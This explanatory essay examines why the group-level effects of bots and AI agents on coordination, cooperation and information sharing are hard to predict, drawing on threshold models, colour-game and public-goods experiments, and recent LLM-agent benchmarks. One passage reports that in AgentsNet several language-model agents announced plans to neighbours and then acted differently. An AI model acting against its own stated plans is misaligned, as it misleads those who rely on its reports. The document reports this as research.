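# Why the Collective Effects of Intelligent Algorithms on Coordination and Information Sharing Are Hard to Predict

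## The claim and the basic ideas behind it

Algorithms take part in much of what people do together. They rank the news, set prices, trade shares, help to edit Wikipedia and suggest whom to date, and some now carry out tasks for a single user without step-by-step instructions. Each program affects its user, but many of them at once also affect whether people coordinate their plans, how much they contribute to shared resources, and what a group as a whole comes to know. A property of the whole group, such as whether it reaches agreement or how long everyone waits, is a *collective outcome*. Researchers in computer science, sociology and economics have argued that the collective outcomes of algorithms are hard to predict even when each program is simple.

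### The argument of *Machine behaviour*

The broadest form of the claim comes from *Machine behaviour*, a review in *Nature* by Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019). They called for a new field that would study algorithms roughly as biologists study animals, by observing what they do in their surroundings as well as by taking them apart. They begin their case with the number of algorithms in daily life. Credit-scoring programs determine loan decisions, pricing programs change what different customers pay, dispatch programs shape where police patrol, and trading programs buy and sell faster than any person can. They add that autonomous agents are increasingly likely to affect collective behaviours "from group-wide coordination to sharing".

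The paper does not define "sharing" in that phrase, and the one study it cites for the sentence, a 2017 experiment in which people and simple programs played a colour game, is about coordination. The word could mean sharing a resource, as when drivers split a road network between them, or sharing information, as when someone posts the answer to a question where others will find it. Both belong to the subject, since algorithms now play a part in both.

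The premise about numbers has grown firmer since 2019. Edelman reported in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (2026) that the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August. Personal AI agents, which carry out tasks for one user, are newer. CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Muse, the agent of the technology company Meta, in a month and a half. Roughly a quarter of them were using it daily in October, according to Meta's own count, cited in Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption*. Such an agent affects more people than its owner. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives selling a car for more and lowering a bill as typical uses,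 and both involve another party.

Rahwan and colleagues argue that the programs themselves are hard to understand. The code that specifies and trains a model can be short, but the trained model is so intricate that its own makers struggle to explain how it turns an input into an output. Companies keep much of the most widely used code and data secret, so outsiders often see only the inputs and outputs. The researchers think access to the code would not solve the problem, because source code can be a poor guide to output and agents can show new behaviour once they interact with the world and with each other. Analysis is harder still when the environment is changing, perhaps because of the algorithm.

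They conclude that because algorithms are both ubiquitous and complex, their effects on humanity, good or bad, are hard to predict. One of their examples is political misinformation. Showing it to a few people may have little effect on a society, while its spread through social media may have a much larger one, and studying a single exposure doesn't reveal how the small effect becomes the large one.

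Rahwan and colleagues offer this as a reason for doing research, not as a measured result. It also combines two separate difficulties. People may not understand an individual program, which better access and better tools for inspecting models could remedy. Or they may understand the program perfectly and still be unable to work out what happens when many people and programs respond to each other. Rahwan and colleagues recognise this, noting that AI systems are so varied and widespread that they would be very hard to study even if the individual algorithms were relatively simple. But they give more space to opacity, and the second difficulty seems more fundamental to understanding how groups behave.

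Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-machine social systems* that the collective outcomes in networks of people and machines "cannot be deduced from either human or machine behavior alone". Even unintelligent programs can produce results that nobody intended when they are numerous and depend on one another. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe machines as more predictable than people. Individually, machines tend to be more persistent, more precise and less open to influence.

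Tsvetkova and colleagues distinguish three layers in how a group that includes machines differs from an all-human one. First, machines act differently from people, so the outcome shifts even if no human notices that machines are present. Second, people treat machines differently, for example by cooperating less with a partner they know is a program, and machines also deal with each other. Third, all these interactions influence one another. Suspecting that a machine is present can change how people behave, and watching machines interact can change how people act towards other people. Mixed groups are hard to predict because a complete description of the program would cover the first layer and very little of the other two.

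Tsvetkova and colleagues write in their abstract that collective outcomes cannot be deduced, but in the body of the review they write that these outcomes "cannot be necessarily deduced" from individual preferences and behaviour. The weaker wording is better supported, because some groups are easy to predict and a narrative review of selected examples can show that surprises happen but not how often.

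More recently, the claim has spread to groups that contain no people. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that nobody can reliably infer collective behaviour from the individual agents alone, and that researchers should study it at the level of the society. They would not count trading algorithms as a society of agents, because such programs rigidly execute preset strategies and any collective pattern results strictly from human design choices. That is a fair account of what causes the patterns, but it does not mean that designers can foresee them. Rahwan and colleagues list flash crashes, in which interacting trading programs contribute to a sudden collapse of prices, among the clearly unintended consequences of algorithms.

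### Terms

Rahwan and colleagues use "AI agents" for both simple and complex algorithms. Two separate terms make the experiments easier to compare. A *bot* is a program that takes part in a group as a member and follows fixed, usually simple, rules. An *AI agent* is a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. The *individual design* of a bot or AI agent consists of its rules or model, its goal, its instructions and the information it receives.

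*Coordination* means adjusting one's actions to those of others when everyone gains from a good fit. Drivers coordinate when they all keep to the same side of the road. Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that coordination can also mean acting differently from one another, for instance when people try to avoid a traffic jam.

*Cooperation* means giving something up so that others benefit, even though one would be individually better off not doing so. A roommate who cleans a shared kitchen is cooperating, because she would be better off every evening leaving the dishes to someone else. Coordination involves no such temptation, since no driver wants to drive on the left once everyone else drives on the right.

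*Information sharing* means making what one knows available to others, directly or through a common store such as a website. A hiker who reports on a trail forum that a bridge is down is sharing information. Sharing can involve either of the other two problems. Writing the report takes effort and mostly helps strangers, and the report helps them only if they look at the same forum.

A group is in an *equilibrium* when no member can do better by changing only their own action. For example, everyone in an office may keep using an awkward old messaging program because nobody gains by switching alone. If a better program exists and a joint switch would help everyone, the office is also stuck at a *local optimum*, a state that no member can improve alone although a better one exists for the group. A *convention* is one of several equally good options that a group has come to share, such as driving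 on the right. *Algorithmic monoculture* occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, so that their choices and errors are alike. If every bank in a town uses the same credit-scoring program, they will all refuse an applicant whose score is wrongly low.

### One hundred people and one changed threshold

The idea that a group can behave differently from the sum of its members is much older than the study of algorithms. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) put it in a form simple enough to check by hand. He considered decisions with two options where the costs and benefits depend on how many others choose each, such as joining a riot, going on strike, adopting birth control in a village where few use it yet, or walking out of a dull lecture. A person's *threshold* is the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits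 of acting begin to exceed the costs for that person, who then acts too.

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, on the verge of a riot. One person has threshold 0, one has threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two people are now rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

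Now suppose the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2. The instigator breaks the window as before, but nobody joins in, because the two next most willing people each need to see two others rioting first. The riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, and no survey of attitudes would distinguish the two crowds. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would nonetheless report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. Because groups with almost identical members can behave in opposite ways, it is risky to infer the members' dispositions from the group's behaviour, or the reverse.

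The general rule takes one line. Let r(t) be the proportion of the crowd rioting at step t, and let F(x) be the proportion whose threshold is x or less. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

because those who riot at the next step are exactly those whose threshold the present number satisfies. The crowd comes to rest where F(r) = r.

The effect also occurs in less contrived crowds. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 25, and varied only the spread. As the standard deviation rises, the final number of rioters increases gradually to about six. Then, at a standard deviation of about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100. Granovetter could explain the jump mathematically (two of the points where F(r) = r merge and vanish) but saw no obvious sociological reason why so slight a change in a crowd should matter so much.

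Not all crowds are this fragile, however. Granovetter and his collaborators simulated crowds in which people give more weight to the behaviour of friends than to that of strangers. Almost any such influence disrupted the original crowd, which had one person at every threshold, and its most common result became a single rioter. The altered crowd hardly changed, and its riots rarely grew beyond five to ten people.

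Small random errors by individuals can make a large enough group more predictable. In Granovetter's model, people act exactly when the count reaches their threshold. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave simulated people a small chance of error, about 3 percent on average, so that someone might occasionally join too early or hang back too long. They drew the thresholds for 100 crowds of 100 people from the bell curve at its critical spread. With exact thresholds, a quarter of the crowds mobilised nearly everyone and the others stalled. With the errors, the crowds converged on full participation within about 25 steps, because a stray early joiner could bridge a gap in the thresholds. Crowds of 1,000 converged even faster, but groups of ten stayed nearly as unpredictable as before.

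Random errors can also make outcomes harder to predict. If a crowd has far too few instigators and its members follow their thresholds exactly, we can safely predict that a riot will fail. If members sometimes make random errors, riots will start in some of these crowds but not others. Granovetter's pair of crowds therefore proves that nearly identical groups can have different outcomes, but how often this happens depends on the size of the group, the noise in its members' behaviour and the exact spread of their thresholds.

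### What a forecast can get wrong

"Hard to predict" covers several kinds of error, and a forecaster may make one without the others. The threshold model makes them easy to tell apart because we can work out every case exactly.

The most serious mistake is to get the *direction* of an effect wrong. Suppose that a campaign changes all 100 people in the original square until each has a threshold of 1. The average threshold falls from 49.5 to 1, so people are on average far more willing to act. Yet nobody does, because the instigator, whose threshold was 0, now also waits for someone else to act first. Macy and Evtushenko draw the same contrast between an eager group that fails to mobilise and a less eager one that succeeds. The real cases that Tsvetkova and colleagues collected also show effects in both directions. Trading algorithms improve liquidity (the ease of buying and selling) but also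 cause price spikes and crashes. Bots can help a group to coordinate by adding some randomness, and can hinder it by failing to adapt.

A forecaster may correctly predict the direction of an effect but misjudge its size. In the original square, raising one person's threshold from 1 to 2 cuts the riot from 100 people to one, but the same one-point increase in another person's threshold, from 90 to 91, cuts it only to 90.

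When a group has several equilibria, it can also be hard to predict which one it will reach. Suppose thresholds again follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, and people go home if too few others are rioting. Granovetter's equation then has two stable equilibria, one with about one rioter and one with nearly everybody rioting. A crowd that starts with no rioters ends up with about one. If some accident brings out 15 people at once, the riot grows until nearly everybody joins, but if it brings out only 14, the number falls back to about one. A forecaster who knew both equilibria precisely could still predict the wrong one without knowing how many people were rioting at the start.

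The last failure concerns the *tipping point*, the value of some condition at which the group's behaviour changes abruptly. In the same example, about four people riot when the standard deviation of the thresholds is 12, and almost everyone riots when it is 12.5. Someone who understands the mechanism perfectly, but has measured the standard deviation with an error of a few percent, cannot predict whether a few people or almost everyone will riot in a real crowd near the tipping point.

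Which of these errors matters most depends on the decision being made. Someone deciding whether to add a bot to a group can tolerate a poor estimate of the size of its effect, but not a mistake about whether it helps or harms. Someone running a system that works well may care mainly about how close it is to a tipping point.

### Prediction from design and prediction from observed groups

A collective outcome can also be forecast in two ways. *Prediction from design* uses only knowledge of the design of the individual algorithms. *Prediction from observed groups* uses a model fitted to observations of groups of the same kind.

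Adding a bot to Granovetter's square shows the limits of predicting collective effects from an algorithm's design. Suppose the bot follows one simple rule, which is to riot whatever the others do. In the original crowd it makes no difference to the people, since all 100 riot anyway. In the altered crowd, the bot and the instigator make two rioters, which is enough for both people with threshold 2 to join, and everyone else then follows in turn. The bot raises the number of human rioters from 1 to 100. In a third crowd, where every person has a threshold of 5, the bot riots alone. Its rule is the same in all three cases and anyone can read it, but its effect depends on the thresholds of the people in the crowd, which are not part of the rule.

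On this reading, nobody can deduce group effects from the machine alone because they lack the other information they would need. Anyone who had the full list of thresholds could calculate the result in each square. In practice no one has such a list, and the methods that Rahwan and colleagues recommend (randomised experiments, inference from observational data, and statistics on whole populations) are ways of learning about groups by observing them.

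Observing many groups may still not be enough to predict what the next one will do. Granovetter imagined a large city in which every threshold from 0 to 99 percent is equally common and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37 percent of those crowds will contain no instigator, meaning nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14 percent will contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. So over half will end with at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly one person at each threshold. An observer who had studied the city for years could estimate the odds well and still not know what the next crowd would do. Some researchers hope to find laws that carry over from one set of groups to another, which would ease the problem.

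Observers have even less evidence when a technology is new. In Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to become more valuable to people once many people and businesses use it, through the kind of network effect that built the company's social media business. He was forecasting a collective outcome when Muse had been on the market for about six weeks. The forecast was based on social media users, who had no agents negotiating for them.

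## How a few bots help or hinder a group that must coordinate

In Granovetter's square, a bot that always riots can bring out a whole crowd or make no difference, depending on who else is there. Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested something similar on real people in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, using the colour game that Rahwan and colleagues cited as evidence about coordination. Three simple bots helped groups solve a shared puzzle much faster, but only with one setting of the bots' rule and in one kind of position.

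### The colour game

Shirado and Christakis recruited 4,000 people online and ran 230 games. Each player held one of 20 positions in a network and chose its colour (green, orange or purple), which they could change at any time. Players directly linked to each other were neighbours, and two neighbours with the same colour were in *conflict*. The group won when no conflicts remained. Players saw only their own and their neighbours' colours, so a player without conflicts could still be waiting for players elsewhere in the network to resolve theirs.

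Everyone received $2 for taking part and a bonus of up to $3, which shrank as the minutes passed. If the game reached five minutes, it stopped and nobody got a bonus. The game therefore tested coordination rather than cooperation.

The researchers built a new network for each game by adding positions one at a time. Each new position had two links, which were more likely to go to well-connected positions, so a few players had many neighbours and most had only a few. The puzzle could always be solved with three colours but never with two. The number of solutions varied widely between networks, from 6 to 13,824. Six is the minimum because swapping the colours in any solution produces five others.

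Thirty games had only human players. In 180 others, bots filled three of the 20 positions, and the 17 people did not know that bots were playing. Every 1.5 seconds, roughly the time a person needs to react, each bot checked its neighbours' colours. It kept its own colour if no other was less common among them, and otherwise switched to the least common one. Computer scientists call such a rule *greedy* because it takes the best immediate step without looking further ahead.

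Shirado and Christakis then added *noise*. With a fixed probability of 0, 10 or 30 percent, a bot ignored its neighbours and picked one of the three colours at random. They placed the bots in the three positions with the most neighbours ("central"), the three with the fewest ("peripheral"), or three chosen at random.

### How a mistake can free a stuck group

Greedy play can trap a group in a local optimum. Suppose that Ana and Ben are neighbours and both are green. Each also has one orange neighbour and one purple neighbour. Ana has exactly one conflict whichever of the three colours she chooses, and so does Ben. Neither gains by changing colour, so both stay green and the conflict remains.

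Now suppose that Ana turns orange by mistake. This ends Ben's conflict, but Ana now clashes with Cleo, her orange neighbour. Cleo's only other neighbour is green, so Cleo can turn purple and end the last conflict. Ana's mistake left the number of conflicts unchanged but moved the conflict to someone who could resolve it.

The bots' rule gives a rough estimate of how long such a rescue would take. A random pick differs from the bot's present colour two times in three, so a bot with 10 percent noise in Ana's place would leave green after 15 decisions on average, or about 22 seconds. With 30 percent noise it would take about 7 seconds. But noisier bots also disrupt parts of the network that are already in order. Together, three bots with 30 percent noise randomly change colour about once every 2.5 seconds, compared with once every 7.5 seconds at 10 percent noise.

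People make such moves too. In the all-human games, groups did best when their three best-connected players chose a colour that increased their own conflicts in 2 to 10 percent of the cases where they could have. This is a correlation from only 30 games, so chance could have influenced it, but it fits the reasoning.

### One setting out of nine

The table gives the share of games solved within five minutes and, in brackets, the median time to a solution, counting unsolved games as 300 seconds. The all-human groups solved 67 percent of their games, with a median of 232 seconds. Each combination of noise and position was tested in 20 games.

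| Position of the bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45% (300 s) | 55% (269 s) | 50% (297 s) |
| Central | 60% (171 s) | 85% (103 s) | 50% (298 s) |
| Peripheral | 50% (267 s) | 65% (159 s) | 70% (71 s) |

Only the central bots with 10 percent noise clearly helped. Groups with these bots solved 17 of 20 games and cut the median time from 232.4 to 103.1 seconds. In seven of the nine combinations, groups with bots solved a smaller share of their games than groups without any. None of these differences is statistically reliable by itself, but they don't support the idea that adding helpful-looking bots is at least harmless.

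The central, slightly noisy bots helped most in the harder networks, which had few winning colourings, and helped less as the number of solutions grew. Presumably, people needed little help when they could find one of several thousand solutions by themselves.

To compare the bots with better-informed help, Shirado and Christakis ran 20 further games in which they worked out a winning colouring beforehand and fixed the three central positions at the right colours throughout. Those groups solved 90 percent of their games, in a median of 133 seconds, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result with the slightly noisy bots. The bots acted only on local information, but the experimenters needed a map of the network to know which positions were central, so the comparison makes the bots look slightly better than it should.

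### Effects on people with no bot beside them

A bot's direct effect is to free a stuck neighbour. Shirado and Christakis also measured how people themselves played, using what they called the errant colour change rate. This is roughly how often people in a locally good position chose a colour that increased their own conflicts, out of the times they could have. In all-human games the rate averaged about 4 percent.

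Central bots without noise made the people around them more rigid. There were fewer conflicts, but those that no single player could resolve lasted longer, and players with a moderate number of neighbours got stuck the most. Bots with 30 percent noise made players across the whole network choose more erratically, even those with few links, so the group spent as long in conflicts that no single player could resolve as it would have without bots.

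When bots had 10 percent noise, well-connected people became more willing to make errant choices, while people at the edges of the network became steadier. Among people with equally many neighbours, each neighbour that was one of these bots raised the odds of an errant choice by about a fifth. Unresolvable conflicts became shorter across the network, including those between two people who had no link to any bot. This probably happened because a bot's change of colour led the person next to it to respond, which changed what that person's other neighbours saw.

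When asked afterwards how satisfied they were with their neighbours, people rated the noisier bots lower and the noiseless ones highest. Anyone who chose the noise level by these ratings would have picked a setting where groups solved 60 percent of the games over the one where they solved 85 percent.

In a further experiment with 340 people, the players' screens showed which neighbours were bots. Shirado and Christakis report no significant difference from games in which the bots were not identified. However, groups that were told took about 50 seconds longer, and 20 games per version are too few to rule out a real slowdown of that size.

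### How strong the result is

The evidence for the best-performing combination comes from a few statistical tests. A test comparing all the conditions gave P = 0.024, meaning that if the bots made no difference, results at least this uneven would occur about 2.4 percent of the time. Comparing the groups that had the best-performing bots with the all-human groups gave P = 0.015.

But making nine comparisons raises the chance of a fluke. A strict correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by nine, which gives 0.0056, and the p-value of 0.015 doesn't meet it. When Shirado and Christakis adjusted for the number of solutions in each network, the p-value dropped to 0.005, which just meets it. Most of the evidence comes from the groups' speed. On success rates alone (17 of 20 against 20 of 30), chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five, by Fisher's exact test.

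The effect of 10 percent noise in central positions is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the estimate of how it varies with network difficulty is even less precise. In the model that combines noise, position and difficulty, the confidence interval for the special advantage of slightly noisy central bots runs from about 3 to 359,000. In the table, games with peripheral bots at 30 percent noise had the fastest median time, 71 seconds, yet six of the 20 never finished. This may be chance in which networks those games were assigned, or it may be an effect that 20 games are too few to establish.

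Two features of the game favour noise. First, the game ended as soon as the last conflict disappeared, so bots could not disrupt a finished solution. In a team that had to stay coordinated for a month, noisy members would keep causing disruption after they had stopped being useful. Second, players in the colour game lost nothing personally by clashing with a neighbour for a few seconds. In *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, a commentary published alongside the experiment, Gächter (2017) pointed out that people in supply chains or large organisations often have local incentives as well as shared ones, and may refuse to leave a position that suits them.

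Gächter illustrates the point with the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they catch only if both go for it, and a rabbit, which either can catch alone. In models where players occasionally make mistakes, groups drift towards the rabbit, the safe but worse outcome. The same happens in experiments with large groups in which everyone plays everyone else. But groups often reach the better outcome when people play only with their neighbours in a network, particularly when some players have many links. So whether noise moves a group out of a bad equilibrium or into one can depend on the game.

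### What simulated agents add

The experiment tested three amounts of noise and one type of noisy behaviour. Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, explored many more by replacing all the people with simulated agents. They used two colours and networks that can always be solved with two colours, which let them work out some cases exactly.

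The smallest trap in their game is a "bowtie" of six agents. Two central agents are neighbours, and each has two outer neighbours of its own. If both central agents are green and all four outer ones are orange, the only conflict is between the central two. Either of them would have two conflicts if it turned orange, so both stay green. This trap is harder to escape than Ana and Ben's. Jones and colleagues had their agents choose at random between equally good colours, so Ana would sooner or later have moved without any noise, but a central agent in the bowtie has no equally good colour to switch to.

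The outer agents have no conflicts, but one of them can still end the deadlock by turning green for no reason. The central agent beside it then has two green neighbours and one orange, so it switches to orange. Its other outer neighbour then switches to green, which removes the last conflict.

Jones and colleagues checked every possible starting colouring and every order in which the six agents could take their turns. Greedy agents got stuck in 29 cases out of 120, or about 24 percent. The researchers then let a fraction ρ of agents make random choices, in one of two ways. Agents of the first kind, like the 2017 bots, may choose at random at any time. Agents of the second kind do so only when they have a conflict that they cannot remove. If the level of noise is modest and the game goes on long enough, the chance of ending in deadlock is approximately

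(29/120)(1 − ρ)⁶ for the first kind and (29/120)(1 − ρ)² for the second.

Each exponent is the number of agents whose random moves can break the deadlock, which is all six under the first rule but only the central pair under the second. With ρ = 0.15, the proportion of bots in the 2017 experiment, the chance of deadlock falls from 24 percent to about 9 percent under the first rule and 17 percent under the second. Jones and colleagues suggest this may be why so few bots had such a large effect on people.

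In simulations with 50 and 500 agents, the best amount of noise depended on the rule, the size of the network and the average number of neighbours. Noise of the first kind helped in small, sparse networks but hindered in dense ones, where each wrong colour clashes with many neighbours. No amount of it worked well in large, sparse networks. When nearly all the agents could be noisy, the best rule let an agent choose at random only if it was stuck and had seen no neighbour move recently. Plain greedy agents always did better at first, and the noisy ones overtook them only later, so the choice of bot also depends on how soon the group needs an answer.

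These results come from agents that never get bored, copy each other or guess what a neighbour is doing. The bowtie analysis also breaks down with three colours, for which the traps are larger and more complicated. A network's difficulty is also hard to measure. Jones and Winkeler (2026), in *Counting Strict Gridlock on Graphs*, argue that the number of winning colourings, the main measure in the 2017 experiment, doesn't capture how hard the task is for players with limited information. They propose counting deadlocks instead, though so far only for the reverse task, in which everyone must agree on one colour, as when a population settles on a convention. Shirado and Christakis tried a second measure, the average number of steps that a simple random search needed to find a winning colouring, and it tracked the number of winning colourings almost perfectly.

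### Other tasks and newer agents

A later experiment from Christakis's laboratory shows that the 2017 approach transfers poorly to a different task. In *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups*, Ueshima, Jones and Christakis (2024) had 125 groups of 15 people search for a hidden noun. Guesses closer in meaning to the target earned more points, and players could see their neighbours' guesses and scores. Two bots passed words between distant parts of the network, choosing either a random one of their neighbours' latest guesses, the guess most similar to the rest, or the least similar.

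No type of bot improved on the groups without bots overall. The bots that passed on the most similar word did help when the puzzle was easy, with few or no decoy words to mislead people. They improved only the average quality of the guesses, and Ueshima and colleagues found no significant effect on the best guess in each game. These bots amplified what the group already half agreed on, whereas the useful bots in the colour game were erratic and helped on hard networks. Random relays gave no clear gain in the word puzzle, though a randomly relayed word is not quite the same as noise, since it comes from a person.

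Researchers have since put AI agents through similar tasks, mostly in groups without people, and the agents show both of the weaknesses that slightly noisy bots corrected in people. Some change their choices too often. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares human groups with groups of language models in a game where players separately choose numbers that must add up to a hidden target. Players learn only whether the total was too high or too low, and sometimes by how much. When people learned the size of the error, they corrected too little and gradually settled down. In the largest groups, 19 percent of people kept the same number for a whole game, which no model ever did. The models mostly overcorrected, so their totals swung back and forth around the target. They finished faster than people in some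 small groups, but they rarely improved from one game to the next. The problem is overreaction to feedback more than randomness, though the effect on the group resembles that of the bots with 30 percent noise.

Agents can also get stuck when they all act at once. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) placed language models on rings of 3, 5 and 11 positions with only two colours, so at least one pair of neighbours always had to share a colour. If all the agents start with the same colour and keep switching at the same time, they all keep matching their neighbours. OpenAI's o3 escaped this loop by waiting a turn to see whether its neighbours would switch first. The smaller GPT-4.1 Nano barely improved on its starting position. In a few short trials, newer models also escaped, and GPT-5.1 proposed letting the agent with the lowest identity number move first. On the rings of 5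 and 11, however, a rule with no reasoning, in which each agent updates its colour with a probability of 0.3, came closer to the optimum on average than o3, although o3 was better at keeping a good colouring once the group had found one.

Giving the agents a proven method doesn't reliably fix this. Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 16 agents the same task of colouring a network with three colours, and let neighbours exchange messages, in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*. Without advice, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash typically ended with about three more conflicts than necessary. Pseudocode for the component steps of a simple colouring algorithm reduced this to about two. The complete algorithm helped less, and an outline of its main procedure didn't help at all. With a more complicated search algorithm, some kinds of partial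 advice made the agents perform worse than they did with no advice.

Agents may also abandon the plans they announce. *AgentsNet* (2025), an earlier test of the same kind, includes a game in which several of the eight agents told their neighbours which group they would choose, then chose a different one after hearing the others' plans.

The closest successor to the 2017 design would put a language model in a central position among people, but none of these experiments does so. In *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) conjecture that an AI agent with many links would speed up agreement but risk settling a hard problem too early. The slightly noisy bots had nearly the opposite effect on hard networks. Both could be true, since the 2017 bots had no answer of their own to spread and helped by disturbing settled patterns.

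### What the bot's rule reveals

Someone who knew only the rule the 2017 bots followed could have worked out that an intermediate level of noise would probably be best. A bot with no noise will never leave a position like Ana's, and a bot with a lot of noise will keep disturbing neighbours who are already in order.

Knowing a bot's rule is not enough to predict how much it will help, or whether it will help at all. Groups that included bots with 10 percent noise solved 85 percent of their games when the bots were in central positions, 65 percent when they were in peripheral positions and 55 percent when their positions were random. Groups without bots solved 67 percent. A designer who tested these bots in the best-connected positions and then placed them at random in a network could have been wrong even about whether they would help or hinder the group.

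A designer who also had a map of the network could simulate the game, but would have to assume how often people stray from the greedy rule. The natural choice is about 4 percent, the rate in the all-human games. With bots in the network, that rate rose or fell depending on the bots' noise and the player's place in the network. Shirado and Christakis learned this only by watching people play.

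## How bots change who cooperates with whom

The colour game tested coordination. Researchers often study cooperation with a *public-goods game*, in which players decide whether to pay for something that benefits the group. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, ran such a game on a network and added bots. Bots that only set a good example had little effect, while those that influenced who was linked to whom could make cooperation rise instead of decline, but only under some rules.

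### Paying five cents to give ten

Sixteen people played in each session, and each started with links to four or five neighbours on average. In every round, a player could cooperate, paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each one 10 cents, or defect, paying nothing and giving nothing. Players had to make the same choice for all their neighbours. The game lasted 30 rounds, but the players didn't know when it would end. They won $9.50 on average.

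Suppose Dana has five neighbours, three of whom cooperate. She receives 30 cents whatever she does. If she defects she keeps all of it, and if she cooperates she pays out 25 cents and keeps 5. For a player with k neighbours, m of whom cooperate, the earnings in cents are

10m − 5k for cooperating and 10m for defecting.

Defecting therefore always earns 5k cents more in that round. But if everyone has five neighbours, each player earns 25 cents a round when all cooperate and nothing when all defect.

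The same earnings can be calculated link by link. Two linked cooperators each gain 5 cents a round from their link. When a cooperator is linked to a defector, the cooperator loses 5 cents and the defector gains 10. So a cooperator's earnings depend heavily on whether their neighbors cooperate.

After each round, players saw what their neighbours had done, and the software picked 5 percent of all pairs at random, about six per round. One player in each pair could cut the link if the two were neighbours, or create one without asking the other if they were not. That player knew whether the other had just cooperated.

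### Five kinds of bot

Shirado and Christakis gave each of the 16 people one bot as an extra neighbour. Some bots always cooperated. Others played *tit for tat*, copying their person's move from the previous round. The rest always cooperated and also gave their person one extra chance per round to change a link with another human. Depending on the condition, these bots offered to make a randomly chosen change, link their person to someone who had just cooperated, or cut their person's link to someone who had just defected. People could decline.

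The table gives the average share of people who cooperated in the first and last rounds, over eight sessions per condition.

| What the bots offered | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A random change of link | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A cut from a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

When the bots only cooperated or only played tit for tat, cooperation declined much as it did without bots. The payoffs may explain why tit for tat failed. A player with five human neighbours and one bot pays 30 cents to cooperate, and the bot returns 10. If j of a player's k neighbours repay cooperation in this way and the others don't react, steady cooperation is profitable only when 10j is greater than 5k. More than half of the neighbours must therefore reciprocate, so one bot among six neighbours is far too few.

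The same strategy can work well in a pair, where a player's only neighbour is the one who reciprocates. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, found that people cooperated more with a partner playing tit for tat than with one choosing at random, and that the gap widened over ten rounds. Similarly, in a simulation by Hintze and Adami, *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024), replacing some players with agents that had to cooperate did not promote cooperation among the rest, but replacing them with agents that mimicked the players did.

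### Why offering links to cooperators failed

Shirado and Christakis tried a conciliatory approach in which bots offered defectors links to cooperators, whose company might encourage them to change. But cooperation fell about as fast as it did without bots, even though the same number of randomly chosen offers had kept it steady.

A new link affects both people it connects, so an introduction that helps one can hurt the other. Suppose Dana is defecting and a bot introduces her to Eli, who cooperates. Dana now gets another 10 cents a round without changing her behaviour. Eli already had five neighbours, four of them cooperating, and earned 15 cents a round. He now pays for a sixth neighbour who gives him nothing, so he earns 10 cents, and the share of his neighbours who cooperate drops from 80 to 67 percent. If a bot had instead helped him cut his link to the one defector he already had, he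 would have earned 20 cents, and all his neighbours would have been cooperators.

People's choices fit this account. From the decisions in all the sessions, Shirado and Christakis estimated that a person was more likely to cooperate when more neighbours, and a larger share of them, were cooperating. Controlling for the number and share of cooperators, having more neighbours made a person less likely to cooperate. Adding a cooperator therefore has opposing effects on Dana that roughly cancel, while adding a defector only makes Eli more likely to defect. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, a later study of network games, calls the two mechanisms social loafing, where people feel that their contribution matters less in a larger group, and social contagion.

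Cutting links to defectors reversed the process. The groups had fewer links at first, but people later formed new ones, and by the last round the networks were as dense as those without bots. Cooperators clustered together and gradually began to earn more than defectors, which happened in no other condition. *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar effect among simulated agents that learn by trial and error. Being able to cut links let cooperators protect themselves, but agents that started with no bias towards cooperating still never learned to cooperate.

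Offering people links to cooperators can still help. In a second experiment, Shirado and Christakis added a single bot with five links to each group of 16 people. The bot cut its own links to neighbours who defected and formed links with cooperators. If a cooperating neighbour had a link to a defector, the bot suggested cutting it. If all of that person's neighbours were cooperating, it suggested adding another cooperator. Cooperation improved substantially compared with groups that had no bot. By the later rounds, more than half of the bot's interventions were offers of links to cooperators, which had failed as a fixed rule. Unlike the fixed rule, this bot made the offer only to people who were already cooperating, so both people gained from the new link.

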